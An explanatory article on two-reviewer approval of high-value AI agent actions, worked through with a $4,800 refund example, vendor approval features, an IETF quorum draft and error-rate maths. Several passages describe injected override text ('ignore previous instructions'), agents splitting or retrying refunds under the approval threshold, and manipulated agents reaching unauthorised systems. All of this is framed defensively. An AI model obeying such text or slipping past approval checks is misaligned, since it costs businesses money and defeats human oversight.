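# Two-reviewer voting on high-value AI-assisted decisions such as large refunds

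## What two-reviewer voting is and where it comes from

Two-reviewer voting is a rule that a costly action goes ahead only if two different people review and approve it. Banks and accounting departments have long used similar rules for transfers and cheques. Some organisations now apply rules like these to actions that an AI system has prepared, such as large refunds.

In an invented example, a customer tells an online furniture shop that an order arrived damaged and asks for a refund. The shop's customer-service agent (an AI system that reads messages and can operate the shop's software) looks up the order and proposes refunding $4,800. The shop lets the agent pay small refunds unaided but applies a stricter approval rule above a threshold of $2,000. The refund is therefore held while two employees each review the case and vote. The shop pays only if both approve.

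The agent here is the proposer, the party that prepares the action for approval. The two employees are reviewers, who each vote to approve or reject it. Because the shop requires two approvals, this is a two-reviewer vote; if it required only one, it would be a single-approver gate. The word "vote" is slightly misleading because the decision to pay must be unanimous, so either reviewer can block the payment.

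The shop makes a wrong approval if it pays a refund when the customer's photographs show somebody else's broken sofa, and a wrong rejection if it refuses a customer whose sofa did arrive broken. Requiring a second approval is meant to prevent wrong approvals, but it also gives a valid claim one more chance to be rejected.

### An AI that recommends and an AI that pays

How much the vote matters depends on what the AI can do without it. In some systems, the AI can only make recommendations. It reads the claim and displays "refund $4,800" on an employee's screen, and the employee makes the payment. A human is therefore involved even if no one designed an approval rule.

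OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, written for product and engineering teams, uses "agent" only for systems in which the model controls the workflow and chooses which tools to use, which excludes simple chatbots. One of its code samples gives an order-management agent a tool for tracking orders and another for starting a refund. When an agent connected to the payment system has a refund tool, a refund can begin as soon as the software runs the agent's request, with no human involved unless someone has added a step that requires one.

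It therefore matters whether the reviewers act before or after the payment. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO's) rulebook for federal agencies, distinguishes preventive controls, which stop an unwanted event before it happens, from detective controls, which find it afterwards so that someone can correct it. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they are generally the most cost-efficient. A two-reviewer vote is preventive only if the agent cannot pay without it. Having two employees review a list of yesterday's refunds may be useful, but it isn't a vote, because the refunds have already been paid.

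None of this settles how many people should approve a decision. OpenAI lists authorising large refunds among the high-risk actions that should trigger human oversight until confidence in the agent grows, but it doesn't say how many people should be involved. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises one reviewer for low-risk changes and stricter approval for financial transactions, but leaves it to the company's risk policy whether "stricter" means one reviewer or several. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes default approval rules for refunds that AI agents create. So a company that requires two human votes on a $4,800 refund needs its own reasons for that choice.

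### Separation of duties, maker-checker and the two-person rule

The reasons mostly come from older rules, which people built against somewhat different dangers.

Separation of duties is the very old accounting ancestor of two-reviewer voting. At the royal granaries of ancient Egypt, two scribes kept independent records of what came in and went out, and a third compared them. The modern form splits a transaction into jobs and gives them to different people. GAO says authority, custody and accounting should be kept separate. In the furniture shop, that means the employee who authorises a refund shouldn't also be able to move the money and write up the books, because someone who could do all three could pay a friend and hide it. The method is meant to reduce fraud, waste and abuse, though GAO concedes that it can't rule out collusion between employees.

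Like separation of duties, a two-reviewer vote requires more than one person, but it gives both reviewers the same job. Separation of duties does not in itself require anyone to repeat a colleague's work, so the bookkeeper who records the refund doesn't decide again whether the sofa was broken. In this respect, the vote is closer to the two Egyptian scribes than to a modern accounts department.

Banks added a check on the transaction itself. In their maker-checker arrangement, one person, the maker, creates a payment and another, the checker, examines and approves it. Kayhan (2024), who works in fraud risk management at Citi, explains the scheme to the bank's business customers in *Why Dual Approval Matters*. According to Kayhan, it guards against fraud by staff and mistakes such as a mistyped account number, a wrong amount or a breach of internal procedure. It also guards against scams that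 trick an employee into paying and criminals who log in with a stolen password. In both cases, a criminal who has fooled or impersonated one employee still has to get past another.

People often call two-reviewer voting the four-eyes principle, the general rule that at least two people must take part in a sensitive transaction. *Dual approval*, from the banking platform Pismo, lists issuing a refund among the processes that a client can place under maker-checker, where one person makes the request and another approves it.

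The military two-person rule is meant to prevent anyone from acting alone where a single act could be catastrophic. Iklé (1958), in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, a memorandum for the think tank RAND, proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves. Iklé later recalled, in a passage reposted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, that the RAND study had also recommended keeping two people in charge of critical controls at all times. Before these reforms, Iklé wrote, a single airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon.

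The two-person rule in the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) covers both incorrect and unauthorised acts, so it guards against mistakes as well as sabotage. It sets up "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person in the zone has the opportunity to tamper, even if that person touches nothing.

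The Air Force also requires each of the two people to know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect a wrong step promptly. Two people who both hold only interim certification cannot form a team. Little else about a weapons crew resembles a refund desk, since crew members watch one physical act together, while refund reviewers may work in different cities and never speak. But the competence requirement seems to carry over unchanged. An employee who can't open the order record, or has never read the refund policy, can vote but has no way to notice that the agent got the case wrong.

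Computer security has since borrowed the military phrase. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* reproduces a control from the security catalogue of NIST, the US standards agency. The control requires two authorised people to approve a privileged command before it runs. It is also called "two-person control", and its stated purpose is to reduce the risk from insiders.

### Two parties, but how many humans?

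These names refer to processes that require different numbers of people. Citi and Pismo use "dual approval" to mean one request plus one approval, while NIST's "dual authorization" requires two approvals. When a person makes the request, two people handle the payment under dual approval and three under dual authorization. If an AI agent makes the request instead, those numbers fall to one and two.

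| Arrangement | Who prepares the refund | Who approves it | Humans who look at it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maker-checker | A person | One other person | 2 |
| Agent with a single-approver gate | An AI agent | One person | 1 |
| Agent with a two-reviewer vote | An AI agent | Two people | 2 |

Suppose the furniture shop runs its agent through ordinary maker-checker software. The agent files the $4,800 request and one employee approves it. At most one person has examined the request, but the four-eyes rule looks satisfied because the log lists a requester and an approver. If the employee is rubber-stamping, which means approving without examining the case, no human has examined the request.

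A clerk who enters a $4,800 refund has usually read the complaint first and may well notice something odd before a checker sees the request. This check never had a name, so its loss is easy to overlook when an AI agent prepares the request instead. Adding a second reviewer brings the number of people who look at the refund back to two, but it doesn't fully replace the clerk's check. The clerk started from the customer's own letter, while both reviewers may start from the agent's write-up of it.

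An agent plus one employee may already amount to two checks if the agent reads more carefully than the clerk did. For honest errors that could be true, depending on the agent, and a company could measure it. Deliberate deception is a harder case because the customer writes directly into the agent's input. OpenAI illustrates its section on safeguards with a message that tells the system to ignore its previous instructions and send the writer $1,000. A human clerk would not need a software filter to handle that message. A company that hasn't tested its agent against such messages has little basis for counting it as one of the two reviewers.

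Software developers face the same counting problem with code. At their highest level, SLSA's *Source requirements*, part of a software security framework, call for two "trusted persons", meaning humans the organisation has authorised, to agree to every change in a protected branch (a guarded line of a project's code). These can be the author and one reviewer, or two separate reviewers. An earlier draft, SLSA's *Source integrity threats*, requires one approval if the proposer is trusted and two otherwise. It also applies two-person review to changes written by robots.

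The *Source* requirements let an organisation give a "trusted robot" a perpetual exception. SLSA's example is Dependabot, a bot that updates the outside components a project relies on. To qualify, a robot must have an identity and a codebase that nobody can influence unilaterally. A refund agent might meet that definition, since customers can't edit its code. But they can steer it through what they write, which the definition doesn't cover, so the exception looks like a poor model for refunds.

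GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, limits who can approve work done by its AI agent, Copilot. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when Copilot finishes a task and asks the user for a review, that user's approval does not count toward the number the project requires, so somebody else has to approve. This rule treats the person who works with the agent as part of the proposing side, which is stricter than maker-checker software that only logs the agent as the requester.

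GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot's approval can also count toward the required number. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to particular files. When it is on, a project that requires two approvals can get one from a person and one from Copilot. A refund policy would also let an AI supply one of the approvals if it required "two approvals" rather than approval by "two different people."

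European law has used the stricter wording at least once. The passage of the EU's AI Act that Blue Note Logic reproduces covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Whoever uses such a system may not act on an identification until at least two natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers the requirement disproportionate. The rule doesn't apply to refunds, but it shows legislators requiring two humans, rather than two parties, to check a machine's initial answer. Much like the Air Force, they also require those people to be competent.

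### Refunds that no reviewer sees

In two-reviewer voting, reviewers can vote only on proposals that reach them. Suppose the sofa really was broken and the shop owes the customer $4,800, but the agent misreads the returns policy and refuses the refund. Because the agent proposed no refund, the reviewers have nothing to vote on and don't know the case exists. Adding more reviewers would not correct this wrong rejection.

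The agent can also mistakenly set the amount too low for the refund to go to a vote. If it values the damage at $1,200, the refund falls under the shop's $2,000 threshold and goes out $3,600 too low, without human review.

OpenAI recommends a second trigger for human involvement besides high-risk actions: the agent should hand a case over when it exceeds a set limit on failures, for instance when it still can't work out what the customer wants after several attempts. That would help some of these customers, but it would miss cases where the agent understood the request, applied the wrong rule and closed the ticket, because the software would detect neither a failure nor a risky action. To find those cases, the shop needs something other than a vote, such as an appeal route to a human or regular checks on a sample of the claims the agent refused. Both are detective controls in GAO's sense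 and depend on someone reopening a case the agent has closed.

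## From refund request to payment: the threshold, the two votes and the release

The agent's proposal for the $4,800 sofa refund contains an amount, an order number, a card or account to pay, and usually a reason. The shop's software needs the first three in a fixed format because later steps check them. If the agent wrote only "refund the sofa in full", somebody would have to work out the amount later, and the reviewers might approve one sum while the payment system sent another.

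Ordinary software can immediately refuse a proposed refund that is larger than the original payment or would go to a different card. It checks the proposal against the shop's order database, which records the price paid and the card used. The customer can't change these records by writing to the agent. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends an automated first pass that removes actions that break policy, so that people see only the ambiguous ones. The shop should include automatic refusals in its sample checks of refused claims.

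### The threshold test

The software then tests the proposal against the threshold and pays the refund, holds it for approval or blocks it. The payments company Stripe lets administrators build this test from conditions. An amount condition holds a refund only if it exceeds a set figure. An actor condition depends on who requested the refund, such as a member of staff or a program with an "agent-tagged API key" (a code that identifies the program, tagged to show that it is an AI agent). A rate condition holds refunds once requests in a given period exceed a limit.

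Administrators can join conditions with "and" or "or". The furniture shop uses "and" because it wants to hold only refunds that the agent requested and that exceed $2,000. With "or", the software would also hold every smaller refund the agent requested, even for a $6 delivery charge, and every refund over $2,000 that staff entered.

Some refunds can skip review because of how the rule is set up. Stripe's amount condition applies only to refunds above the threshold, so with a threshold of $2,000, a refund of exactly $2,000 is paid without review. By contrast, the rule in Qonto's *How do I set up a 4-eye policy for payments?*, a guide for business account holders, covers transfers at or above the threshold. The actor condition works only if the shop's developers gave the agent a tagged key, so a rule written for agents won't apply if they reused an ordinary one.

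A rule about refunds doesn't cover other ways of crediting a customer. Stripe lists credit notes and changes to a customer's balance as separate actions, and its default rules for agents include refunds but not these two. A shop that relied on the defaults could hold a $4,800 refund for review but let through a credit of the same amount to the customer's balance.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises companies to let fixed rules decide how much approval an action needs, not a language model that has read the same untrusted content. The customer's complaint is untrusted content, and it might include the sentence "this is a routine adjustment that needs no approval". A language model that sorts refunds by risk might be swayed by that, but a rule that compares the 4,800 refund with the 2,000 threshold gives the same result whatever the customer writes. AWS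 also allows a model's opinion as an extra input if fixed rules re-check it. A cautious company would let that opinion raise the level of approval required but never lower it.

AWS suggests that the rules account for the kind of action and signals such as frequency, time of day, the source of the request and recent anomalies. The rules also have to run outside the agent, and AWS recommends enforcing them at the gateway between the agent and its tools. Telling the agent in its prompt to "ask before refunding more than $2,000" is much weaker, because nothing stops the payment if the agent ignores the instruction.

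DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study in which tests at a large life insurer showed that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files.

A fixed rule still can't catch a refund that the agent has set too low. The shop could instead apply the rule to the price of the damaged item, which it takes from its own records, but this would send many more cases to the reviewers.

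Anyone who can edit the threshold can raise it to avoid the vote. By default, Stripe lets only administrators edit it, and a company can also require approval for changes to its approval rules. AWS warns about a less visible way to avoid the vote, the "persistent trust grant", where a reviewer approves a pattern of action once and later actions that match it go ahead without another vote. A grant for "all refunds", for example, would let every later refund skip the vote. AWS advises companies to limit each grant to a specific command, form of request or resource, and to exclude higher-risk operations or require someone to reconfirm them at intervals.

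### One large refund in several small pieces

Splitting a refund can get it past a per-transaction limit, because the limit applies to each refund separately. A $2,000 threshold would hold the $4,800 sofa refund but not three refunds of $1,600. If the rule holds refunds above an amount T, a total of A gets past it in A/T pieces, rounded up. For the sofa, A/T is 2.4, which rounds up to three.

Splitting a refund doesn't require bad intent. If the order had been for a sofa, an armchair and a table, an agent that refunds line by line would produce three modest refunds. A dishonest customer could ask for the money in instalments. The agent could also get under the threshold without being asked to. When an agent's request needs approval, Stripe's system returns an error labelled `approval_required` and files the request for review. An agent that tries variations after an error might then send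 a smaller refund, which would go through. The original $4,800 request would still be in the queue, and if a reviewer approved it later, the customer would receive both refunds.

Stripe's rate condition counts requests, not money, so it doesn't solve this problem. Three refunds in an afternoon are normal for a busy agent, and a limit strict enough to catch them would also hold many $15 refunds.

A running total does count money. Before paying a refund of x, the software calculates P, the total refunds the customer has received or is due to receive over, say, the past 30 days. It holds the refund if P + x is more than $2,000. The first $1,600 refund goes out because the total is only $1,600. The second would bring the total to $3,200, so the software holds it, and it holds the third as well. The customer can still get up to $2,000 without a vote, but no longer $4,800.

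One total isn't enough, because there are several ways to spread the money:

- A patient customer can wait for the 30 days to pass and claim again. A total for each order, which never resets, stops repeated claims on the same sofa.
- A customer can claim on several orders, which the total for each customer catches, or open several accounts, which it misses. A total for each card or bank account catches some of those cases.
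- Many customers can each claim a little. Suppose 300 people learn a form of words that persuades the agent to refund $1,500. The shop would lose $450,000 without any customer passing the threshold. If the shop also caps the agent's unreviewed refunds at $20,000 a day, the software pays 13 of them ($19,500) and holds the fourteenth.

The total has to include refunds that the software has started but not finished. Otherwise, if three requests arrive in the same second, the software may check each against a total of zero and pay all three. The usual remedy is to reserve the money for one request before checking the next, and to cancel the reservation if the reviewers reject the refund.

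Reviewers also need to see the total. If the second $1,600 refund reaches them without mention of the first, they'll vote on what looks like a modest claim for part of a sofa.

### The case file and the queue

Once the software has held the $4,800 refund, it has to send the reviewers the information they need to judge it. Across its two guides, AWS recommends a file with the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data it relied on, a history of its actions and the likely consequences. For the sofa, that would include the customer's own message, the photographs, the order record, the refund policy and any earlier refunds. AWS lists sending reviewers only the proposed action as a common mistake, which turns the review into a formality.

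That mistake is easy to make with ordinary payment software. Stripe lets the agent's software attach a justification to an approval request, and the sample text in Stripe's instructions is "Customer support request for Jenny Rosen". A reviewer who sees only that line knows who asked for the money but can't tell whether her sofa was broken.

The full record is often too long for a notification, so AWS tells companies to save it first, then notify the reviewers and let them open it through the same login they use to vote. If reviewers approve by email, a temporary link can take them to the file. If the customer sends a new photograph after the first vote, having a fixed copy also lets the shop tell that the second reviewer is about to judge a different case and ask the first to look again.

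The refund has to wait while reviewers vote. In one arrangement that AWS describes, the workflow issues a token that identifies the paused refund. An approval application shows the case to a reviewer and returns the token with the answer, so reviewers never operate the payment workflow directly. A badly designed wait can cause a failure. On one AWS service for running agents, a session ends after 15 minutes of unanswered health checks, so an agent that only waits for a vote may shut down before the vote arrives.

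The request also has to reach people who will act on it. A Stripe administrator can designate reviewers by name or by role, but Stripe emails only those designated by name. If the shop designates "all Administrators", nobody receives an email, and the refund may sit unnoticed until somebody opens the dashboard. AWS recommends monitoring the length of the approval queue, which would reveal this mistake fairly quickly.

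### How many votes, and whose

A company can combine votes in several ways. The main ones differ in what happens when a reviewer objects or is away.

| Rule | What releases the refund | If one reviewer rejects | If one reviewer is away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one of three | One approval from anyone in the pool | The refund ends if the first answer is final | Either of the others can vote |
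| Two of two | Approval from both named reviewers | The refund ends | The refund waits |
| Two of three | Approval from any two | The other two can still release it, unless each reviewer has a veto | The other two can vote |
| Ordered, two steps | Approval from the first reviewer, then the second | The refund ends | The refund waits at that reviewer's step |

The quorum is the number of approvals required. A quorum of two from a pool of three mainly helps with absences. Suppose each reviewer is at work on 90% of days, independently of the others. Two named reviewers are both available on 81% of days, while at least two of three are available on about 97%. Requiring two approvals from three reviewers also changes the number of wrong approvals and wrong rejections compared with requiring both of two, so the shop shouldn't treat it as the same rule with better holiday cover.

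Ordered approval works well when reviewers know different things. A customer support reviewer might first decide whether a sofa was broken, and a finance reviewer might then check the amount. But the finance reviewer usually knows that a colleague has already said yes, so the second review may not be independent.

In Stripe's procedure, the first in the table, an administrator may designate many reviewers, but only one of them decides. Only one active rule can apply to an action, so a company can't get a second approval by adding a second rule. It could collect the first vote in its own software, then send the refund to Stripe with an agent-tagged key and treat the approval in Stripe as the second vote. It would then have to make sure that nobody votes in both places. Stripe stops people from approving their own requests, but it would record the agent as the requester and have no record of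 who cast the first vote. The simplest solution may be to draw the two groups of reviewers from different departments.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents on its network, includes sample code for several approvers that covers the core of a two-reviewer vote in about twenty lines. The code refuses a second approval under the same user name, counts approvals and releases the action when the count reaches the required number.

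The vote-counting function in the same sample doesn't check whether the voter is on a list of reviewers or is the person who made the request. It accepts whatever name the calling code supplies, so one person could vote twice under two names. In Cloudflare's separate sample screen for a single approver, the "Approve" button sends the name "admin" regardless of who clicks it. These omissions are reasonable in teaching code, but a shop that copies it needs to take the voter's identity from the login.

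Deciding whom to exclude as the requester is also hard when the requester is an AI. Qonto bars the person who starts a transfer from approving it, even if that person owns the account. Stripe treats an agent's key as an independent actor, so the sole user of an account may approve refunds that their own agent proposes. This prevents the agent from paying by itself, but an owner can still tell the agent what to propose and then approve it. To stop people from approving their own requests this way, a company has to name a person responsible for each agent and bar that person from voting on its proposals, much as GitHub does with Copilot's users.

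### A detailed specification of the vote

Schrock (2026), in *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*, specifies these checks in far more detail than the product guides do. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is one company's individual draft, has no standing as an IETF standard, and expires on 10 March 2027. Schrock's team tested it by checking that their own verifiers in three programming languages agreed with one another, which isn't evidence about how the procedure works in a company.

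Under the draft, the company writes a policy that sets how many approvals are required, who can give them and in what roles, whether order matters, and a time window. Each reviewer approves by signing the action with a cryptographic key stored on their own device. The software that would carry out the action then runs several checks, most of which apply to refunds.

| What the software checks | An invented refund that it would stop |
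| --- | --- |
| Every signature is valid | One of the two signatures is a forgery |
| Every signature covers this exact action | The reviewers signed for $4,800 and the agent sends $8,400 |
| Every signer is on the list in the right role | A warehouse employee with a genuine key signs |
| The signers are different people, and none is the requester | One reviewer signs twice |
| The signers used different keys | One employee's phone is registered under two names |
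| There are enough signers | Only one approval has arrived |
| The signers followed the order, if there is one | Finance signed before customer support |
| All signatures fall within the time window | The second arrives a day after the first |

If any check fails, or the software encounters something it doesn't recognise, it doesn't release the refund. Engineers call this "failing closed". The software must treat a refund with only one of the two approvals exactly like a refund with none.

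The system checks the exact action using a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the refund's details. If the amount, payee or order number changes, so does the hash. Each reviewer's signature covers the hash of the $4,800 refund, so an agent can't collect two approvals and then attach them to a different payment. Without this protection, the reviewers would in effect be approving a case number, and whoever controls the case could change the payment after they approve it.

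An honest change to the refund amount also requires a new vote. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI safety priorities from more than 100 contributors, describes LangChain software that lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject an agent's action. Suppose the first reviewer approves $4,800, but the second finds that the customer already had a $600 discount and edits the amount to $4,200. Each amount now has only one vote, so the first reviewer has to vote again.

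Schrock applies the same principle to the policy. A signature made under one version can't count under another, so nobody can collect one approval and then lower the quorum to one.

Proving the order of two signatures is harder. In earlier versions of the draft, the second reviewer signed a fingerprint of the text that the first reviewer was going to sign. Anyone could prepare that text in advance, so the second reviewer could sign first and the chain would still look correct. In the September 2026 version, the second reviewer signs a fingerprint of the first reviewer's completed signature, which doesn't exist until the first reviewer has signed. This feature is optional, and in the draft's plain ordered mode the software checks only the claimed signing time in each signature.

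If all these checks pass, they establish at most that two enrolled keys were used to approve this exact refund under this exact policy. They don't establish that two people examined the photographs. Schrock writes that valid signatures don't prove that a person understood what they approved, or did so voluntarily. The second signature in a chain doesn't prove that its signer saw the first.

### Rejection, silence and time limits

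One rejection ends a two-of-two vote. If only two of three reviewers need to approve, the company must decide whether two approvals override a rejection or each reviewer has a veto, and the software must enforce that decision. Cloudflare's sample defines a list of rejections, but the function that counts approvals doesn't read it, so two approvals would release the action however many rejections were on the list.

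In the draft, Schrock treats a rejection as a signed, final decision rather than a missing vote, so a denied authorisation can never become an approved one. For votes with several approvers, however, Schrock says only that whoever relies on the result can count the denial as evidence against the action. The company therefore has to decide whether one denial out of three is a veto.

A final rejection is also easy to get around if the agent can file the refund again. A new request for the same sofa might go to more lenient reviewers, or to the same two on a busier day. Customers sometimes have new evidence, so the shop can't forbid all repeat requests, but it can attach the earlier rejection and its reasons to any new request on the same order.

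Reviewers may also fail to answer. The products and the draft set very different limits for this:

- Stripe's approval requests expire after 14 days.
- Cloudflare's example waits seven days for an answer. Another of its examples sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after 24.
- Schrock's default is 900 seconds, or 15 minutes, but it runs from the first signature to any later one, not from the original request.

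The short window in the draft limits the time a criminal has to steal the second approval once the first exists. It would suit an urgent transfer where both reviewers are on duty. At a refund desk where reviewers work different shifts, a 15-minute window would cause many valid refunds to fail, and a day or two seems more sensible.

If reviewers don't decide in time, AWS recommends sending the request to other reviewers or to management, or falling back on a safe default, which typically means blocking the action. Blocking protects the shop's money but not the customer with a broken sofa, whose valid claim fails without anyone judging it. The shop should record an expired request as expired rather than rejected, and reopen it. Stripe reports expiry and rejection as different events, but Cloudflare's sample log accepts only "approved" or "rejected", so it has no entry for an expired request.

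Escalating a case can change the voting rule without anyone noticing. Suppose one reviewer has approved the refund, the other is ill, and the software passes the case to a manager. If the manager's approval counts as the missing vote, two people have still approved. But many workflows let a manager decide the whole case alone. If neither reviewer had voted yet, the $4,800 would then go out with only one person's approval, and this would happen on the busiest days. It is safer to let managers cast missing votes but always require votes from two people.

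### Release and log

Once two reviewers have approved the payment, Schrock requires the software that carries it out to repeat all the checks itself, even if the software that collected the votes has already run them. Otherwise a false report of two approvals, caused by a fault in the voting software or by a criminal who controls it, could release the payment.

The payment must also happen only once. If the connection fails just after the shop sends the refund, the software may have no confirmation that the money moved. If it did move, a careless retry would bring the total paid to $9,600. Schrock's draft lets software use a set of approvals at most once, so a second attempt would fail unless the reviewers voted again.

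The agent shouldn't be able to rewrite the request at this stage. In one of Cloudflare's designs, the software records the agent's proposed call with all its details, pauses, and runs that same call after approval. This is safer than telling the agent "you may now refund the customer" and letting it compose a new request.

While the reviewers were deciding, the customer might have got the money back through their bank, or another employee might have sent a replacement sofa. A final check of the order takes almost no time and could prevent the shop from compensating the customer twice, even if both reviewers were right to approve the refund.

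Stripe processes an approved refund automatically and then reports whether it succeeded or failed. An approved refund can still fail, so a shop that tells the customer "your refund is on its way" as soon as the second reviewer votes may be wrong.

AWS recommends logging each reviewer's identity and decision, the action under review, any escalation, and the times at which the reviewer received the request and answered. Those times can help show whether anyone read the file. For a two-reviewer vote, the log should also record the exact amount and payee that each person approved, which Cloudflare's sample audit table doesn't include. Cloudflare's code creates an ordinary table that doesn't prevent later changes, although Cloudflare calls it immutable. A company that expects to investigate its own staff should keep the log where they can't edit it.

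### What products and official guidance require

None of the current products or official guidance discussed here requires two people to approve an AI agent's refund. Stripe's default rules require one, while AWS and Cloudflare let the company choose the number. For bank payments, Kayhan says that Citi's customers can require up to nine levels of approval for high-value or sensitive transactions.

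The nearest thing to an official two-person rule for AI payments came from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally. Its consultation report of 10 June 2026, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, proposed twelve practices for financial institutions. Design Pty, which responded to the consultation, quotes the tenth as calling for "human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value". According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the passage concerned AI agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' funds. It also recommended restricting agents' access to payment systems and recording every transaction they make.

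Because the proposal says "or", an institution could follow it with one human approver. It could also choose the threshold itself. The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's summary, the tenth practice is to keep human supervision effective and in proportion to the risks, complexity and autonomy of each use of AI. All twelve practices are voluntary. They don't cover a furniture shop, though it might reasonably borrow the idea of a stricter rule above a certain amount.

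In its response to the June draft, Design Pty objected that the FSB treated human approval as a control without explaining how an institution creates an approval, keeps evidence of it and verifies it later. Schrock's checks are meant to fill those gaps. Certavixx Technologies, in its *Response to Consultation* on the same draft, supported dual authorisation but wanted it to depend on what a system has the power to do, not on whether its maker calls it "agentic". Otherwise a company could escape the rule by renaming its agent a "workflow tool". Certavixx also complained that the FSB's case studies didn't explain where institutions had set their approval thresholds, or why. In its view, companies have much more trouble setting thresholds than adopting controls in the abstract.

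In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues cite guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority that names four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. A $4,800 refund probably meets the first and perhaps the second, since the shop may struggle to recover money paid to a stranger. But the paper's principle on human oversight contains no two-person rule. Bengio and colleagues expect companies to relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, which for the furniture shop could mean raising the $2,000 threshold or dropping the second vote.

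## How the voting rule changes the number of mistakes

A company can estimate the effect of a second vote from its reviewers' two error rates. The miss rate, m, is the share of bad proposals that a reviewer approves. The other rate, r, is the share of good proposals that a reviewer rejects.

Suppose the furniture shop's agent proposes 1,000 refunds above the threshold, of which 50 are bad and 950 are good. Each reviewer approves 20% of the bad ones (m = 0.2) and rejects 5% of the good ones (r = 0.05). These figures are invented. A single reviewer would approve 10 bad refunds (50 × 0.2) and reject about 48 good ones (950 × 0.05 = 47.5).

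### Two independent reviewers

Suppose two reviewers must both approve a refund, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other any more or less likely. The first reviewer approves 10 of the 50 bad refunds. The second approves 20% of those 10, so the shop pays 2. In general, if each reviewer approves a share m of bad refunds, a share m² gets through.

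A good refund goes out only if both reviewers approve it, which has probability (1 − r)². The shop therefore refuses a fraction 1 − (1 − r)² of good refunds, which is 9.75% here, or about 93 of the 950.

The second vote stops 8 bad refunds but also blocks 45 more good ones. Total mistakes rise from about 58 to 95 because good refunds outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1. If the shop only wanted to minimize mistakes, it would keep the single approver. The second vote makes sense if a wrong approval does several times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

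*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) found both effects in a laboratory. In the first of two experiments, 60 people searched simulated mammograms for a letter E that appeared in a tenth of the images. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. The paired inspectors couldn't see each other's marks, and Cymek combined their results afterwards, counting a letter as found if either had marked it. A two-reviewer vote works the same way, since either reviewer can stop a refund.

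People working alone found 40% of the letters and pairs found 71%. False alarms rose from 1.6 to 3.0 per 320 images, close to the doubling that the formula predicts when r is small. Searching for a letter is very different from judging a damaged sofa, but both kinds of error moved in the expected directions.

### Reviewers who miss the same cases

The figure of 2 bad refunds depends heavily on the two reviewers making their mistakes independently. Suppose that 10 of the 50 bad refunds come with forged photographs good enough to fool any reviewer, and the other 40 are obvious. Each reviewer still misses 20% of the bad refunds, but both miss the same 10, so all 10 still go through after the second vote.

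The correlation between the reviewers' misses, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), measures how close they are to that situation. One way to picture it is that in a share ρ of cases the two reviewers in effect make a single judgement between them, and in the remaining cases they judge separately. A bad refund gets past one judgement at a rate of m and past two separate judgements at a rate of m². Both reviewers therefore miss it at a rate of

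ρm + (1 − ρ)m², which is the same as m² + ρm(1 − m).

If ρ = 0, this is m², the independent result. If ρ = 1, it is m, and two reviewers catch no more than one. With ρ = 0.5, it is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12, so the shop pays 6 bad refunds instead of 2. (ρ can also be negative, for instance if one reviewer is good at spotting forged photographs and the other at spotting wrong amounts.)

The matching formula for wrong rejections is 1 − (1 − r)² − ρr(1 − r). With ρ = 0.5, the shop refuses about 7.4% of good refunds, or 70 of the 950. That is fewer than 93 because the reviewers now tend to reject the same good refunds, and a refund that both reject counts as only one mistake.

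Correlation between the reviewers shrinks the benefit and the harm of the second vote by the same proportion. Independent reviewers stop 8 bad refunds but block 45 good ones, while reviewers with ρ = 0.5 stop 4 and block about 23. Either way, five to six good refunds are blocked for each bad one stopped. But with the correlation, the second reviewer spends just as much time on the cases and stops half as many bad refunds. The ratio also changes if the correlation is different for good and bad refunds, which it may well be.

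Correlation also limits how many wrong approvals a second reviewer can prevent. If the first reviewer misses a bad refund, the chance that the second misses it too is ρ + (1 − ρ)m, which is never lower than ρ. In the illustration, this chance is 60%, compared with 20% for independent reviewers. With ρ = 0.5, adding an equally careful reviewer can prevent at most half of the wrong approvals, however careful both are.

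Reviewers' mistakes can be correlated even if the reviewers never speak to each other. If half of the bad refunds are easy, with a miss rate of 5%, and half are hard, with a miss rate of 35%, the average miss rate is still 20%. But two reviewers who judge each case separately will both miss 6.25% of the bad refunds, rather than the 4% expected if their misses were independent, because their misses fall mostly on the hard ones. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.14.

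Voting theorists often model dependence with an "opinion leader", an outside influence on everyone's vote. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates that model into ordinary correlation coefficients. In a simple version, each reviewer copies the same leader in half of all cases, chosen independently of the other reviewer's, and the leader is wrong as often as they are. Both copy the leader in a quarter of cases, so the correlation between their mistakes, ρ, is 0.25.

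### Estimates of the correlation from other work

The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the nearest measurements come from tasks other than refunds.

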